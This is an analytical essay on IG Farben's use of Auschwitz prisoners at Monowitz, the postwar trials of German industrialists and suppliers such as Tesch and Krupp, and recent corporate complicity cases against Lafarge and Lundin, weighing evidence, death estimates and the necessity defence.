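Farben's managers asked the SS for more guards and "more energetic" Kapos. Heinrich Schwarz, who ran prisoner labour at Auschwitz and later commanded Monowitz, objected that Farben should not tell the SS how to do its job. But the SS eventually agreed and brought in German criminals from other camps, who made Monowitz more dangerous. Farben then tried rewards, such as canteen coupons and visits to a camp brothel, but these did little to raise output. In December 1944, participants at a conference in Katowice acknowledged that the prisoners worked slowly because they were hungry.

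A group of German workers from Schulze, one of Farben's subcontractors, went to Faust's office and said they no longer wanted to see people beaten almost to death. Setkiewicz knows of no other protest by German civilians in Upper Silesia during the war, and he mentions no punishment for this one. Faust told Schwarz that it would be better to move the worst brutality behind the walls of the concentration camp.

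The number of sick prisoners grew quickly after the camp opened. Farben paid a daily rate for each prisoner regardless of how much work he did, and its managers saw the sick as a burden. They refused to set aside more barracks for a hospital and complained to the SS. On 10 February 1943 Gerhard Maurer, the SS officer responsible for prisoner labour, came to Oświęcim. He promised Farben another thousand prisoners and the regular "exchanging" of those who could no longer do hard labour. The number of prisoners at Monowitz had fallen from 3,700 in December to 1,500 in February, but it rose to 3,000 in March and 7,000 by the end of the year.

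The SS took the exhausted prisoners to the main camp, where it killed most of them by injecting phenol into the heart, or to Birkenau, where it gassed most of them immediately. The gas was Zyklon B, which came from a subsidiary of both IG Farben and another chemical company, Degussa.

Farben paid three or four marks a day for each prisoner and nothing extra for a replacement, so it did not have the usual financial reason to keep workers alive. On Banda, by contrast, the plantations needed new slaves to replace those who died, and in the Congo each villager's death left fewer people to collect rubber. Farben's prisoners worked poorly because the SS kept replacing weak prisoners with new ones who soon became just as weak. Hayes calls this a vicious circle of mistreatment and low productivity.

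Responsibility for these deaths was divided between the SS and Farben. The SS decided to kill the sick and carried out the killing. Farben's managers decided how hard people worked, kept the hospital small and asked for replacements. They wanted healthy workers, and there is little sign that they wanted the others dead, so the company accepted these deaths rather than intended them. This assumes that the managers knew what happened to the people they sent away. Setkiewicz thinks it must have been clear to them. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal named Ambros, Heinrich Bütefisch and Walther Dürrfeld as the officials most directly responsible for the construction. Bütefisch went to Auschwitz about twice a year, saw the prisoners at work and visited the main camp. Officials in that position are very unlikely to have believed that thousands of sick prisoners were being sent to Birkenau to recover.

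### An unprofitable factory

Setkiewicz estimates that Farben wasted about half a billion marks on the site. He says the plant produced nothing, though the Fritz Bauer Institute notes that it made methanol in large quantities from October 1943. American aircraft bombed the plant four times in 1944. Farben expected to start making Buna early in 1945, but the Red Army reached Auschwitz in January.

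A shortage of workers was probably a stronger reason for Farben to use prisoners than their low daily rate, which Setkiewicz puts first. Germany had called up eleven million men, and 7.5 million conscripted foreign workers were not enough to replace them. The 20 million marks Farben paid the SS were only about 4 per cent of what it spent on the plant. Even if free workers had cost twice as much, hiring them would have added only another 4 per cent, and they would have worked faster.

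The work ended when Soviet troops approached. Nobody inside the company had stopped it, and no outsider had exposed the camp in time to save the prisoners, unlike in the Congo, where Morel and Casement had exposed the abuses. In January 1945 the SS marched some nine thousand prisoners west, and Hayes estimates that perhaps a third of them died or were killed on the way. At nearby coal mines that Farben owned, prisoners too weak to walk were burned to death in their huts.

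### How many prisoners died

The published estimates differ by a factor of three:

| Source | Deaths | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz Bauer Institute | 25,000 to 30,000 | Prisoners of Monowitz, including those killed at Birkenau |
| Hayes | Nearly 25,000 | Jewish prisoners who worked on the construction of the plant |
| BASF | About 30,000 out of 41,000 | Prisoners of Monowitz and its subcamps, including those at coal mines |
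| Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum | About 10,000 | Prisoners who died as a result of working for Farben |

The subcamps explain part of the difference between the figures. BASF reaches its 30,000 by counting 41,000 prisoners across a larger group of camps, while Setkiewicz says only that Farben used over 20,000 Auschwitz prisoners altogether. But Hayes and the Fritz Bauer Institute apply their figures to the construction site or to Monowitz itself, so the sources do disagree.

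The Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum breaks down its lower figure of 10,000 into more than 10,000 prisoners whom the SS selected and killed, more than 1,600 who died in the Monowitz hospital, several dozen shot or hanged, and several hundred who died before the camp opened. However, these numbers add up to about 12,000. They also seem to leave out deaths on the march of January 1945, which would add about 3,000 by Hayes's estimate.

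The Fritz Bauer Institute gives an average life expectancy of three to four months at Monowitz, which must describe the worst periods or the hardest jobs. Its monthly prisoner counts from November 1942 to December 1944 add up to about 173,000 months of imprisonment. If prisoners had survived only three to four months on average throughout that time, roughly 43,000 to 58,000 would have died, far more than any estimate.

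The best-supported estimate is that about 15,000 prisoners died at the factory site, including deaths on the evacuation march. This is probably a minimum, because it leaves out deaths that were never recorded. A total of 25,000 to 30,000 is more believable if it includes the mines and other subcamps.

### Could the company have refused?

Historians disagree about how much freedom German companies had under the Nazis. Buchheim and Scherner argue in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006) that companies had plenty of room to plan their own production and investment, despite rationing and licensing. Even for war projects, the state generally respected freedom of contract and offered companies a choice of terms instead of using force. On this view, companies that worked with the regime did so mostly because they expected to benefit.

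Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, calls these claims half-truths. He agrees that the regime preferred rewards to punishment, but argues that it punished enough companies to frighten the rest. In 1934 the government forced reluctant firms to pay for Brabag, a new company that made petrol from brown coal. In 1937, when the steel companies resisted the seizure of their ore fields at Salzgitter, Göring threatened to charge their leaders with economic sabotage, and the companies gave way.

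In the 1930s Farben was slow to expand its output of synthetic fibres, so the regime backed five new regional companies to meet the targets and compete with it. Individual executives could also lose their posts, as happened during the war to Paul Reusch, Willy Messerschmitt, Ernst Heinkel and Franz Josef Popp, the head of BMW.

Companies also had trouble when their plans did not suit the government. In 1939, Degussa wanted to build factories for sodium and hydrogen peroxide, but an official withheld permits and materials for three years, and the company lost its lead in both products.

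In these examples, the penalties for refusing were lost markets, forced investment and lost jobs, and the threat to prosecute the steel executives was enough to make them comply without a trial. These pressures were real but much less severe than a threat to anyone's life. Hayes thinks that executives mainly feared losing business to competitors the state would support.

He explains the Auschwitz plant in the same way. Farben expected Buna to be profitable in the long run, but it built so quickly and accepted the location only because its leaders feared for their monopoly. Karl Heinz Roth and Florian Schmaltz attribute more of the initiative to the company. They see the choice of site as serving Farben's own long-term plans, according to a summary from the Wollheim Memorial's website reproduced by the dictionary publisher PONS. In their view, the military's fuel, rubber and explosives would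 be by-products of the chemistry Farben wanted to develop anyway.

Hayes's explanation of the company's motive is convincing because of what had happened with fibres. But his claim that the state insisted on Auschwitz goes further than the judgment of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. According to the tribunal, the ministry asked for a site in Silesia and Ambros recommended Auschwitz.

Building the plant was also a separate decision from using prisoners. Himmler had been offering camp labour to industry since 1934, and every major company at first turned him down. Hayes does not report that any of them suffered for refusing. Their objections were practical, though, so they disappeared once workers were scarce and competitors were taking prisoners. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later claimed that no industrialist was forced to use camp prisoners. He had an obvious interest in shifting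 blame to the companies, but Facing History & Ourselves' *The Business of Slave Labor* finds considerable evidence for his claim.

Buchheim and Scherner replied to Hayes in *Corporate freedom of action in Nazi Germany* (2009), and Schanetzky's *Big Steel and World War II* still describes how freely companies could act as controversial. Schanetzky notes that recent studies have found less coercion than historians often assumed, but that companies' room for manoeuvre shrank during the war, particularly in occupied Europe.

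Farben therefore had some reason to fear refusing to build the plant, but much less to fear refusing to use prisoners. It had even less excuse for how it treated them. Government regulations covered the prisoners' food, clothing and discipline, and the company could not easily have changed those rules. But there is no evidence that anyone made its managers ask for harsher Kapos, keep the hospital small or complain until the SS agreed to replace sick prisoners.

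## The trials of German industrialists and suppliers

Between 1946 and 1948, Allied courts in occupied Germany tried businessmen who had supplied the Nazi regime or used its prisoners. A British court in Hamburg tried three men from a firm that sold poison gas to the SS. American tribunals in Nuremberg tried the coal and steel owner Friedrich Flick, the managers of IG Farben, and the steel and arms owner Alfried Krupp. These four courts convicted 29 of 44 defendants, but they disagreed about how much a businessman had to know to be guilty and how much pressure excused him.

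### Why the companies were not in the dock

In *The IG Farben Trial* (1948), the US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg explained that Farben itself was not on trial and could not be criminally punished. The judges regarded the company as an instrument through which people had acted. The prosecution therefore had to prove that each defendant had either taken part in a crime or known about and approved it. A seat on the Vorstand, Farben's managing board, was not enough to convict him, but acting through the company was no defense if he had ordered or helped with the crime.

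The tribunals applied Control Council Law No. 10, which the four occupying powers had issued in December 1945 to provide for the punishment of persons. American judges were familiar with the idea of a guilty company, since courts in the United States had been fining companies for crimes since before the First World War. The International Military Tribunal, which tried Hermann Göring and other Nazi leaders, had also declared an organisation, the SS, criminal, but this worked by exposing its members to prosecution. Farben had 187,700 staff in 1942, and a similar declaration would have made suspects of many people with no connection to Auschwitz.

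The Allies dealt with I.G. Farben as a company by administrative order. According to Lindner's *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial*, American officials took over its management and assets in their zone in July 1945. That November a Control Council law confiscated the company, and the Allies decided to break it up. Farben lost its independence before any court had examined what its managers had done.

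The Allies had meant to try industrialists alongside the political leaders. Gustav Krupp, Alfried's father, was among the accused in the first international trial, but he had dementia and could not defend himself. Lindner also writes that a second international trial, of Alfried Krupp and several Farben managers, was planned but never took place. The occupying powers held their own trials instead.

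### Bruno Tesch and the sale of Zyklon B

Zyklon B was almost entirely prussic acid and was commonly used to kill lice and other vermin. In *Statement at the trial of Bruno Tesch*, Tesch swore that his Hamburg firm, Tesch & Stabenow, had the sole right to supply it east of the Elbe. The firm took orders, and the manufacturers sent the gas directly to customers. British investigators arrested Tesch in September 1945 after one of his employees reported him, according to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Verbrechen an KZ-Häftlingen* (2017).

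From 1 to 8 March 1946, the British tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying gas used to kill Allied nationals in concentration camps, "well knowing" that the SS would use it for this. *The Zyklon B Case*, a law report on the trial, explains that the prosecution relied on a 1907 rule requiring an occupying army to respect people's lives. The court accepted that a civilian who helped others break the rule was also a war criminal, even if he only sold them something.

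Tesch's lawyer replied that selling a product with a legitimate use could not be a war crime. Camps and barracks needed Zyklon B because lice spread typhus. The case therefore depended on what the three men knew, and the judge advocate, the court's legal adviser, told the court that it had to be sure of three facts:

- The SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B.
- Tesch & Stabenow had supplied the gas.
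- The accused knew that the SS would use it to kill people.

The strongest evidence against Tesch came from his former employees. Emil Sehm, a bookkeeper, testified that in 1942 he had found a travel report in the firm's files. In it, Tesch described a meeting at which senior army officers complained that burying Jews after mass shootings was unhygienic. Tesch had proposed gassing people in a closed room, as his firm did with vermin, and had offered to train SS men. Sehm had copied the main points but burned his note the next day on a friend's advice. Erna Biagini, a typist, remembered a report saying that the gas could kill people as well as vermin. Another typist, Anna Uenzelmann, said that Tesch had told her about the gassing and seemed as shocked as she was.

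The defence argued that these accounts differed and that a careful man was unlikely to leave a state secret where any clerk could read it. Nobody produced the report. Still, three employees independently remembered that Tesch knew in 1942, and Uenzelmann's account is easier to believe because it did not make Tesch look especially wicked.

The size of the orders was weaker evidence. Auschwitz was the firm's second-largest customer in 1942 and 1943, and by early 1944 it was receiving nearly two tons of gas a month. But Weinbacher's lawyer argued that killing even a million people took little gas compared with delousing, so the extra amount would not have stood out. The prosecutor relied on the three employees' testimony, admitting that Tesch could have had very little direct knowledge of how the SS used the gas because it worked in such secrecy. The judge advocate thought the main strength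 of the case was Tesch's character as a businessman, which suggested that he "must have known every little thing about his business".

The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and the British hanged them. No witness had linked Weinbacher to the travel report or to any conversation about killing people. The case against him was that he ran the firm for up to 200 days a year while Tesch was travelling, could read every file, and earned a commission on the profits. He quite likely knew about the killing, but this was weak evidence for a death sentence.

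Drosihn had inspected delousing chambers in several camps and said he had told Tesch that he had seen things there that were contrary to human dignity. The judge advocate advised that knowing about the gassing was not enough to make Drosihn guilty; he must also have been able to influence or prevent the deliveries. Drosihn was acquitted. According to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Tesch & Stabenow Case* (2017), he had also taught courses for the SS, which he denied at the trial, and he returned to the firm as a partner.

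A supplier was therefore guilty if he knew what the buyer would do and had some control over the sale, even if he did not want anyone to die. Tesch's lawyer also asked for a lighter sentence, arguing that the SS would have found the gas elsewhere, but the court sentenced Tesch to death.

### The same gas at Nuremberg, and the ovens of Topf

In the Farben case, the US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg also considered the supply of Zyklon B and acquitted every defendant on that charge. Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, the company through which Zyklon B was sold, and five of the eleven members of Degesch's board came from Farben. The tribunal found that the board seldom met and received uninformative reports. The judges had no doubt that Degesch had supplied gas for mass murder, but they held that large shipments to camps did not prove that the board members knew this, because crowded camps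 also needed insecticide.

Much depended on the testimony of Gerhard Peters, who managed Degesch. He said that an SS man named Gerstein had told him about the extermination programme in the summer of 1943, after swearing him to secrecy on pain of death. Peters testified that he had kept the secret and that none of the defendants knew. He was not a neutral witness, because he had worked for a company they partly owned, but the prosecution had nothing comparable to the evidence from Tesch's office.

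The judges were equally cautious about Farben's drugs. SS doctors had deliberately infected prisoners with typhus to test the drugs, and many died. The doctors' reports to Farben used the word *Versuch*, which can mean "experiment" or "test". The judges held that when the evidence allowed two reasonable readings, they had to choose the innocent one. They also noted that Farben had stopped sending drugs to these doctors once it suspected them. Weinbacher would probably have been acquitted if his judges had applied the same rule to ambiguous evidence.

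J. A. Topf & Sons, an engineering firm in Erfurt, built cremation ovens for Auschwitz and other camps. No British or American court tried its owners. Ludwig Topf killed himself in May 1945, and his brother Ernst Wolfgang moved to western Germany, where investigations against him did not lead to a conviction. In 1946 Soviet officers arrested four of the firm's engineers and managers. One died in custody, and in 1948 the Soviet authorities sentenced the other three to twenty-five years in labour camps.

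The ovens raise the same problem as the gas, since a crematorium is an ordinary product and prisoners were also dying of disease. But Topf's staff had far more opportunity than a gas salesman to see what their customer was doing. Kurt Prüfer, who designed the ovens, repeatedly visited Auschwitz, and the firm also supplied ventilation for the gas chambers at Birkenau. Early in 1943, the camp's building office asked Topf for devices to detect prussic acid in one of the crematoria. Prüfer told his Soviet interrogators that he had known about the gassing since that spring. A confession in Soviet custody needs corroboration, and Topf's work at the camp provides some.

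The argument that ovens burn people who are already dead would have been a poor defence for Topf, because the SS could not have continued killing at the same rate without a way to dispose of the bodies. The ventilation helped even more directly, since it cleared the gas so that the SS could use the chamber again. Under the standard in the Tesch case, the owners and Prüfer would probably have been guilty from the spring of 1943 at the latest, because they had the necessary influence over the work and Prüfer at least had the knowledge.

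### The necessity defence

Managers of companies that used forced labour could hardly say they did not know about it, so they pleaded necessity, meaning that they had acted under a threat that left them no real choice. Under Law No. 10, having followed orders could only reduce the punishment, but the American judges accepted necessity as a full defence. The International Military Tribunal had written that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible", and they took this to mean that someone with no such choice was innocent.

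Flick and five associates went on trial in 1947. Their companies had used foreign civilians, prisoners of war and concentration camp inmates as workers. The tribunal found that government offices set production quotas and assigned the workers, and that managers had no effective way to object. It also described a secret police ready to punish anyone who obstructed the labour programme. It therefore accepted the necessity defence to the slave labour charge for four of the six men.

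The defence of necessity failed for Flick and Bernhard Weiss because of an order for railway wagons. Weiss had sought to build more wagons than the government's quota required, and had obtained Russian prisoners of war to do the work. Flick knew and approved. Since the government had not asked for the extra wagons, the judges concluded that the two men had acted to keep the factory busy, not out of fear. They sentenced Flick to seven years in prison, partly for plunder and for giving money to the SS, and Weiss to two and a half.

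In June 1948 a French tribunal convicted the steel owner Hermann Röchling. He had urged the government to conscript Belgians aged 18 to 25, about 200,000 people, and asked for Russian boys of about 16 to work in the iron industry. In its Farben judgment, the US Military Tribunal at Nuremberg drew on the Röchling and Flick cases to define the limits of the necessity defence. A defendant could not plead necessity if he had helped to bring about the order he was following, had done more than it required, or had acted on his own initiative.

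Under this rule, the judges acquitted the men who ran Farben's factories outside Auschwitz. They accepted that a Farben executive who openly refused to use slave labour would have faced "prompt and drastic retaliation", and that Hitler would have welcomed the chance to make an example of him. But nobody had forced the company to choose the Auschwitz site. Its officials had sought prisoners despite the commandant's reluctance, and Farben had paid to house them. Otto Ambros, Heinrich Bütefisch, Walther Dürrfeld and Fritz ter Meer therefore could not claim necessity.

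The judges also convicted Carl Krauch, who, as a government official, had allocated workers to the chemical industry. They relied partly on a January 1944 letter in which he asked the government not to repress "the initiative displayed by my staff in the procurement of labor".

The initiative rule makes sense in principle, because a threat can excuse only what it causes, but it produced strange results. A manager who accepted a thousand forced workers from the labour office went free, while one who had asked for them went to prison, although the workers suffered in the same way. The rule also depended on the threat being real. The Farben judges inferred the danger mostly from official decrees and the general terror of Nazi rule, and described no industrialist whom the regime had punished for refusing slave labour. Their own findings included a contrary example, in which managers at Farben's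 Bitterfeld factory protested and refused to cooperate when the Gestapo was about to hang five Russians there. The judges thought this had been risky but mentioned no punishment.

The Krupp tribunal took a stricter view of necessity. On 31 July 1948, the day after the Farben judgment, it convicted Alfried Krupp and ten of his eleven co-defendants of using slave labour. The judges held that necessity applied only if a threat had actually overcome the defendant's will, and found that Krupp's managers had wanted the workers. They added that the managers had risked losing their jobs, and Krupp his factories, but that these losses could not justify sacrificing people who had no choice. The law thus required defendants to weigh the threatened harm against the harm they did. Historians of the Nazi economy mostly describe similar penalties for uncooperative companies, such as lost contracts and posts,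 so the Krupp judges' test was probably the better one.

| Trial | Judgment | Main charges | Main defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesch | British court, March 1946 | Supplying gas for murder | Ignorance of how the SS used it | 2 of 3 convicted and hanged |
| Flick | US tribunal, December 1947 | Slave labour, plunder and support for the SS | Necessity | 3 of 6 convicted, with sentences of up to 7 years |
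| IG Farben | US tribunal, July 1948 | Aggressive war, plunder and slave labour | Necessity and ignorance | 13 of 23 convicted, with sentences of up to 8 years |
| Krupp | US tribunal, July 1948 | Aggressive war, plunder and slave labour | Necessity | 11 of 12 convicted, with sentences of up to 12 years |

### Judge Hebert and the responsibility of the board

The Farben prosecutors indicted twenty-four men, but one was too ill to stand trial. According to USHMM's *Subsequent Nuremberg Proceedings, Case #6, The IG Farben Case*, the tribunal convicted thirteen of the others: nine of plunder and five of slave labour, including ter Meer, who was guilty of both. The tribunal acquitted all the defendants of planning or waging aggressive war.

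Fifteen members of the managing board escaped conviction for slave labour. Most of the factory leaders among them sat on Farben's technical committee, which had approved money to house 160,000 foreign workers. The head of the committee's office testified that its members certainly knew the company was using camp prisoners but never discussed it. The majority of the judges accepted that the fifteen knew about forced labour in general. But they found no proof that these men knew how actively Ambros and his colleagues had sought prisoners for Auschwitz, since each leader was mainly responsible for his own factory.

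Paul Hebert, a law school dean from Louisiana and one of the three judges, disagreed. He thought every defendant on the managing board was guilty, along with Krauch and Dürrfeld, the two convicted men who did not sit on it. In his *Dissenting Opinion*, he conceded that the government's labour policy had imposed forced labour on Farben's factories, but he thought the board had willingly adopted it as company policy to keep up war production. He pointed out that Farben's own planners had largely set the quotas that supposedly left the company no choice. He also read Law No. 10 to mean that government pressure could reduce a sentence but not excuse the crime.

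Hebert considered it untenable that Hermann Schmitz, Farben's chairman, should bear no responsibility for slave labour. As quoted in the Mazal Library, he wrote that international law could not operate in "a complete vacuum of legal irresponsibility" when a company as powerful as Farben committed crimes on such a scale. The Mazal Library also preserves an opposing argument that board members were specialists who could not judge each other's fields, so being told about another department's actions did not make them jointly responsible.

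That argument has some force for the details of a chemical process, but understanding what it means to use prisoners as workers takes no special training. Hebert voted to acquit all the defendants of aggressive war despite disagreeing with much of the majority's reasoning, so he did not simply want harsher verdicts. He was right that the board's knowledge of slave labour was hardly in dispute, and that only necessity could therefore excuse its members. His case is strongest on Farben's general use of forced labour and weaker on Auschwitz, where the evidence of what individual board members knew was patchier.

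### Were the sentences too light?

The Farben sentences ranged from one and a half to eight years, including time already spent in custody. Josiah DuBois, who led the prosecution, wrote that they were "light enough to please a chicken thief". His superior, Telford Taylor, thought the evidence against Farben was the strongest in any of the industrialist trials. Lindner quotes one defendant, Heinrich Gattineau, as claiming that prisoners at Auschwitz had benefited from the company's social services. The defendants complained of victors' justice, but August von Knieriem, a lawyer on Farben's board who had been acquitted, conceded that the tribunal had been relatively fair.

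The best defence of the IG Farben tribunal is that it required proof of personal guilt. A court that convicts people because they belonged to a group, or because they probably knew, will sooner or later punish an innocent person. This is a good reason for many of the acquittals, including those over Zyklon B, but it does not explain why the judges gave such short sentences to men whose guilt they considered proven. The judges had called the use of prisoners at Auschwitz a crime against humanity, and had found that Farben knew how the SS treated the prisoners and made their misery worse.

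The judges were lenient partly because they believed that Farben "did not deliberately pursue or encourage an inhumane policy", citing the extra soup and clothing it had provided. This finding is hard to reconcile with the managers' requests for harsher prisoner overseers and for replacements for the sick. On that evidence, eight-year sentences were too short for the men in charge at Auschwitz.

Few of the SS men who had worked with the industrialists faced any court. The SS had 2,006 men and 15 women at Monowitz and its subcamps in January 1945, and the Fritz Bauer Institute counts only four former members later brought to justice. A French military court sentenced Heinrich Schwarz, the commandant, to death, and he was executed in 1947.

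### Early releases and the Wollheim suit

Most of the convicted industrialists did not serve their full terms. Flick and ter Meer left prison in 1950 with time off for good behaviour, and ter Meer became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956. On 31 January 1951 John McCloy, the American High Commissioner for Germany, announced his decisions on many requests for clemency. He freed Alfried Krupp. He also returned the property that the tribunal had ordered Krupp to forfeit, on the ground that no other war criminal had received such a penalty. The last Farben prisoners were also released that year. Many people suspected a political motive, because the Korean War had begun in 1950 and the United States wanted West Germany as an ally, but McCloy denied it.

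Norbert Wollheim, a Jewish survivor of Monowitz whose wife and small son were murdered at Auschwitz, brought a civil suit in Frankfurt in 1951 against what remained of IG Farben. He asked for 10,000 marks for nearly two years of forced labour. Farben argued that the SS had been responsible for the prisoners. In 1953 the court ruled for Wollheim, finding that the company had failed in its duty to protect the people who worked for it. The court did not need to decide what individual managers had known. Farben appealed, and in 1957 it agreed to pay 30 million marks to settle the claims of its former prisoners, most of it to Jewish survivors. Individual payments were usually no more than 5,000 marks.

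## Companies in court for crimes committed by others: Lafarge, Lundin and Cisco

The tribunals of 1946–1948 could send managers to prison but had no power to punish the companies they worked for. French courts can now punish both. On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement maker Lafarge and eight people of financing terrorism in Syria. In Stockholm, two former executives of Lundin Oil are waiting for a verdict on charges of complicity in Sudanese war crimes. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit that accused the network equipment maker Cisco of helping the Chinese authorities find and torture members of a banned religious movement. In all three cases, the company did not command the people who committed the violence.

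### Lafarge's cement plant in Syria

In 2007, Lafarge took over the Egyptian firm Orascom Cement and acquired its unfinished plant at Jalabiya, in north-eastern Syria. The deal added to Lafarge's debts, and the company counted on the plant to earn the money back. Production began in 2010, a year before the uprising against Bashar al-Assad led to civil war. According to Justice Info's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026), other French companies stopped operating in Syria from July 2012. Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff but kept the plant running with Syrian workers, who had to pass snipers and checkpoints to get there. Some told the court that the company had threatened to dismiss them if they stayed away.

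At first Lafarge paid Kurdish groups, which Western governments did not regard as terrorists (Shehadi, *Lafarge found guilty of financing terrorism in Syria and breaching sanctions*). In 2013 and 2014 it used intermediaries to pay three other armed groups: Islamic State, the al-Nusra Front and Ahrar al-Sham. The court put these payments at almost €5.6 million, of which more than €500,000 went to Islamic State (El Baghouani, 2026, *France : Lafarge et les huit autres condamnés font appel de leurs peines*). In return, Lafarge's trucks and workers got passes through checkpoints, and the company could buy raw materials in areas the groups held. The arrangement also helped keep Turkish cement out of the region. It ended in September 2014, when Islamic State seized the plant.

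The payments became a scandal in France in June 2016, when *Le Monde* reported on Lafarge's dealings with Islamic State. That year, eleven former employees and two campaign groups, Sherpa and the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), filed a criminal complaint. The court later said that without such groups and Syrian journalists, the crime would probably have stayed hidden.

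### The Paris verdict

Lafarge's lawyers argued that the armed groups had extorted the money. The judges replied that the company could have closed the plant as soon as it learned of the demands, and that it had gained commercially by staying. Daily Sabah's *Eight former Lafarge execs guilty of financing terrorism in Syria* quotes the presiding judge, Isabelle Prévost-Desprez, calling the relationship with Islamic State a "genuine commercial partnership". The American judges who tried IG Farben's managers had also refused to excuse men who acted on their own initiative. The help against Turkish competitors is especially damaging to the extortion argument, because victims of extortion pay to avoid harm and do not usually gain a better market position in return.

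Christian Herrault, the deputy chief operating officer, said he had kept the plant open so that the employees would still have wages. He described the decision as a choice between two bad solutions. His excuse is weak because Lafarge could have stopped making cement and gone on paying the employees. The judges concluded that concern for the workers was a pretext and that the company had acted for its own financial benefit.

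The parent company also argued that it was not responsible for its Syrian subsidiary because the subsidiary was a separate legal entity. *An unprecedented verdict* (Kiefer and Lavite, 2026) explains why the court disagreed. Lafarge owned 98.7 per cent of the subsidiary, made its strategic decisions and kept it running with loans, and one executive had called it a "paper structure". Kiefer works for Sherpa and Lavite for ECCHR, so neither is a neutral observer, but their account of the reasoning agrees with press reports of the verdict. They add that the court did not require the defendants to share the groups' ideology, only to know what kind of organisations they were paying.

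The court imposed these sentences for financing terrorism and, in the case of the four executives, for breaking sanctions as well:

| Defendant | Role | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lafarge SA | Parent company | None | €1.125 million, the legal maximum |
| Bruno Lafont | Chief executive | 6 years | €225,000 |
| Christian Herrault | Deputy chief operating officer | 5 years | €225,000 |
| Bruno Pescheux | Director of the Syrian subsidiary | 5 years | €225,000 |
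| Frédéric Jolibois | Director of the Syrian subsidiary | 3 years, 2 of them suspended | €80,000 |
| Four others | Intermediaries and security managers | 18 months to 7 years | €20,000 to €225,000 |

Lafarge and the four executives must also jointly pay €4.57 million for breaking sanctions. Together with the company's own fine, this is about as much as Lafarge paid the armed groups. The French penalties are small for a multinational, and much smaller than the $778 million Lafarge agreed to pay in the United States in 2022, when it pleaded guilty to conspiring to support terrorist organisations. The Paris verdict is the first conviction of a company for financing terrorism in France. Some reports call it the first without that qualification, but the American plea came earlier.

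About 190 former Syrian employees received nothing. The court ruled that financing terrorism harms the public interest, not particular individuals, so the employees could not claim as victims.

Lafarge and all eight co-defendants have appealed, and the appeal court will rehear the whole case. Lafont and Herrault went to prison on the day of the verdict. On 26 May the appeal judges released them under supervision and barred them from leaving mainland France, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026). CemNet's *Former Lafarge executives released pending Syria terrorism appeal* gives their bail as €100,000 and €90,000.

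### The open investigation into crimes against humanity

Financing terrorism is a different offence from complicity in an atrocity. Prosecutors had to show that Lafarge gave money to organisations it knew were terrorist, but they did not have to connect a payment to any particular killing. Judges are still investigating whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity, according to a press release from the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026).

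Lafarge has fought the complicity charge, but the Paris appeal court upheld it in May 2022, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, did the same in January 2024 (ECCHR, 2025). The second ruling also cancelled a separate charge of endangering people's lives. No court has yet decided whether Lafarge is guilty of complicity.

Complicity will be harder to prove than the payments. Islamic State began its genocide of the Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq, in August 2014, weeks before it seized the Jalabiya plant. Most of Lafarge's payments therefore came before the genocide, and prosecutors would have to show that the money helped Islamic State commit that crime or others against civilians. The Nobel laureate Nadia Murad and about 430 Americans of Yazidi descent are making a related claim in a US civil suit.

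### Lundin Oil and the Sudanese army

Lundin Oil, a Swedish family company, led a consortium that explored for oil in Block 5A, in what is now South Sudan. Sudan's government had granted the exploration and extraction rights in exchange for fees and a share of future profits. The country had been in a civil war between north and south since 1983. Prosecutors say that after the company found oil in 1999, the Sudanese army and an allied militia fought for control of the area so that exploration could go ahead. The alleged methods include bombing from transport planes, shooting civilians from helicopters and burning crops (Justice Info, *Swedish court to rule in December on oil execs accused in Sudan*). The Dutch peace organisation PAX, which took the case to Swedish prosecutors in 2010, estimates that 12,000 people died (*Final hearing in the Lundin case*, 2026).

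The defendants are Ian Lundin, chief executive from 1998 to 2002, and Alex Schneiter, then vice-president. Prosecutors accuse them of asking the government to make its army responsible for security at the oil field. Both men deny the charges and dispute the prosecutors' account of the company's relationship with the government. When the trial opened in September 2023, Lundin called the accusations "completely false", according to TRT World's *Two oil executives go on trial in Sweden for 'war crimes'*.

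A company in a war zone can lawfully ask a government to protect its staff, so the verdict depends largely on what the two men knew. The Armenian news report *Շվեդ դատախազները պահանջում են բանտարկել նավթային ընկերությունների ղեկավարներին* (mitk.am, 2026) summarises the prosecution's closing argument that the two men understood the army would have to take the area by force. That alone would probably not make them accomplices, because fighting for territory is not in itself a war crime. The more serious allegation is that they kept asking for protection when they knew the army and the militia were systematically attacking civilians.

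The war had begun sixteen years before the company found oil, and the army might have attacked the area anyway. But an accomplice's help does not have to be indispensable, so the company's requests could still count as real help if they influenced where or when the army attacked.

A lawyer quoted in *Lundin Oil Case* (Chang, 2026) says Sweden can try crimes committed in Sudan because they are so serious and because the case has a sufficient connection to Sweden. The investigation took more than a decade and produced an 80,000-page report. The court heard 92 witnesses, including 34 South Sudanese victims. PAX says that some witnesses were threatened and attacked, and that Swedish authorities have opened a separate criminal investigation into whether the defendants were involved.

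Prosecutors want ten years in prison for Lundin, which PAX describes as the maximum, and six for Schneiter. They also want to confiscate the profits the company allegedly made from the crimes. TRT World reported a claim of 1.4 billion kronor ($127 million) when the trial began, but PAX now reports €230 million, so prosecutors have probably raised the amount.

Hearings ended on 28 May 2026, and the court provisionally scheduled its judgment for 3 December. On 30 October it postponed the judgment to 17 February 2027 to allow more time for drafting, according to Stockholms tingsrätt's *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan* (2026). Until then, claims about what the executives knew remain allegations.

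### What an accomplice must know or want

Courts use two main tests for an accomplice's state of mind. Under a knowledge test, a helper is guilty if he knew that someone else was committing or would commit the crime and that his actions would help. Under a purpose test, he must also have acted in order to make the crime easier to commit.

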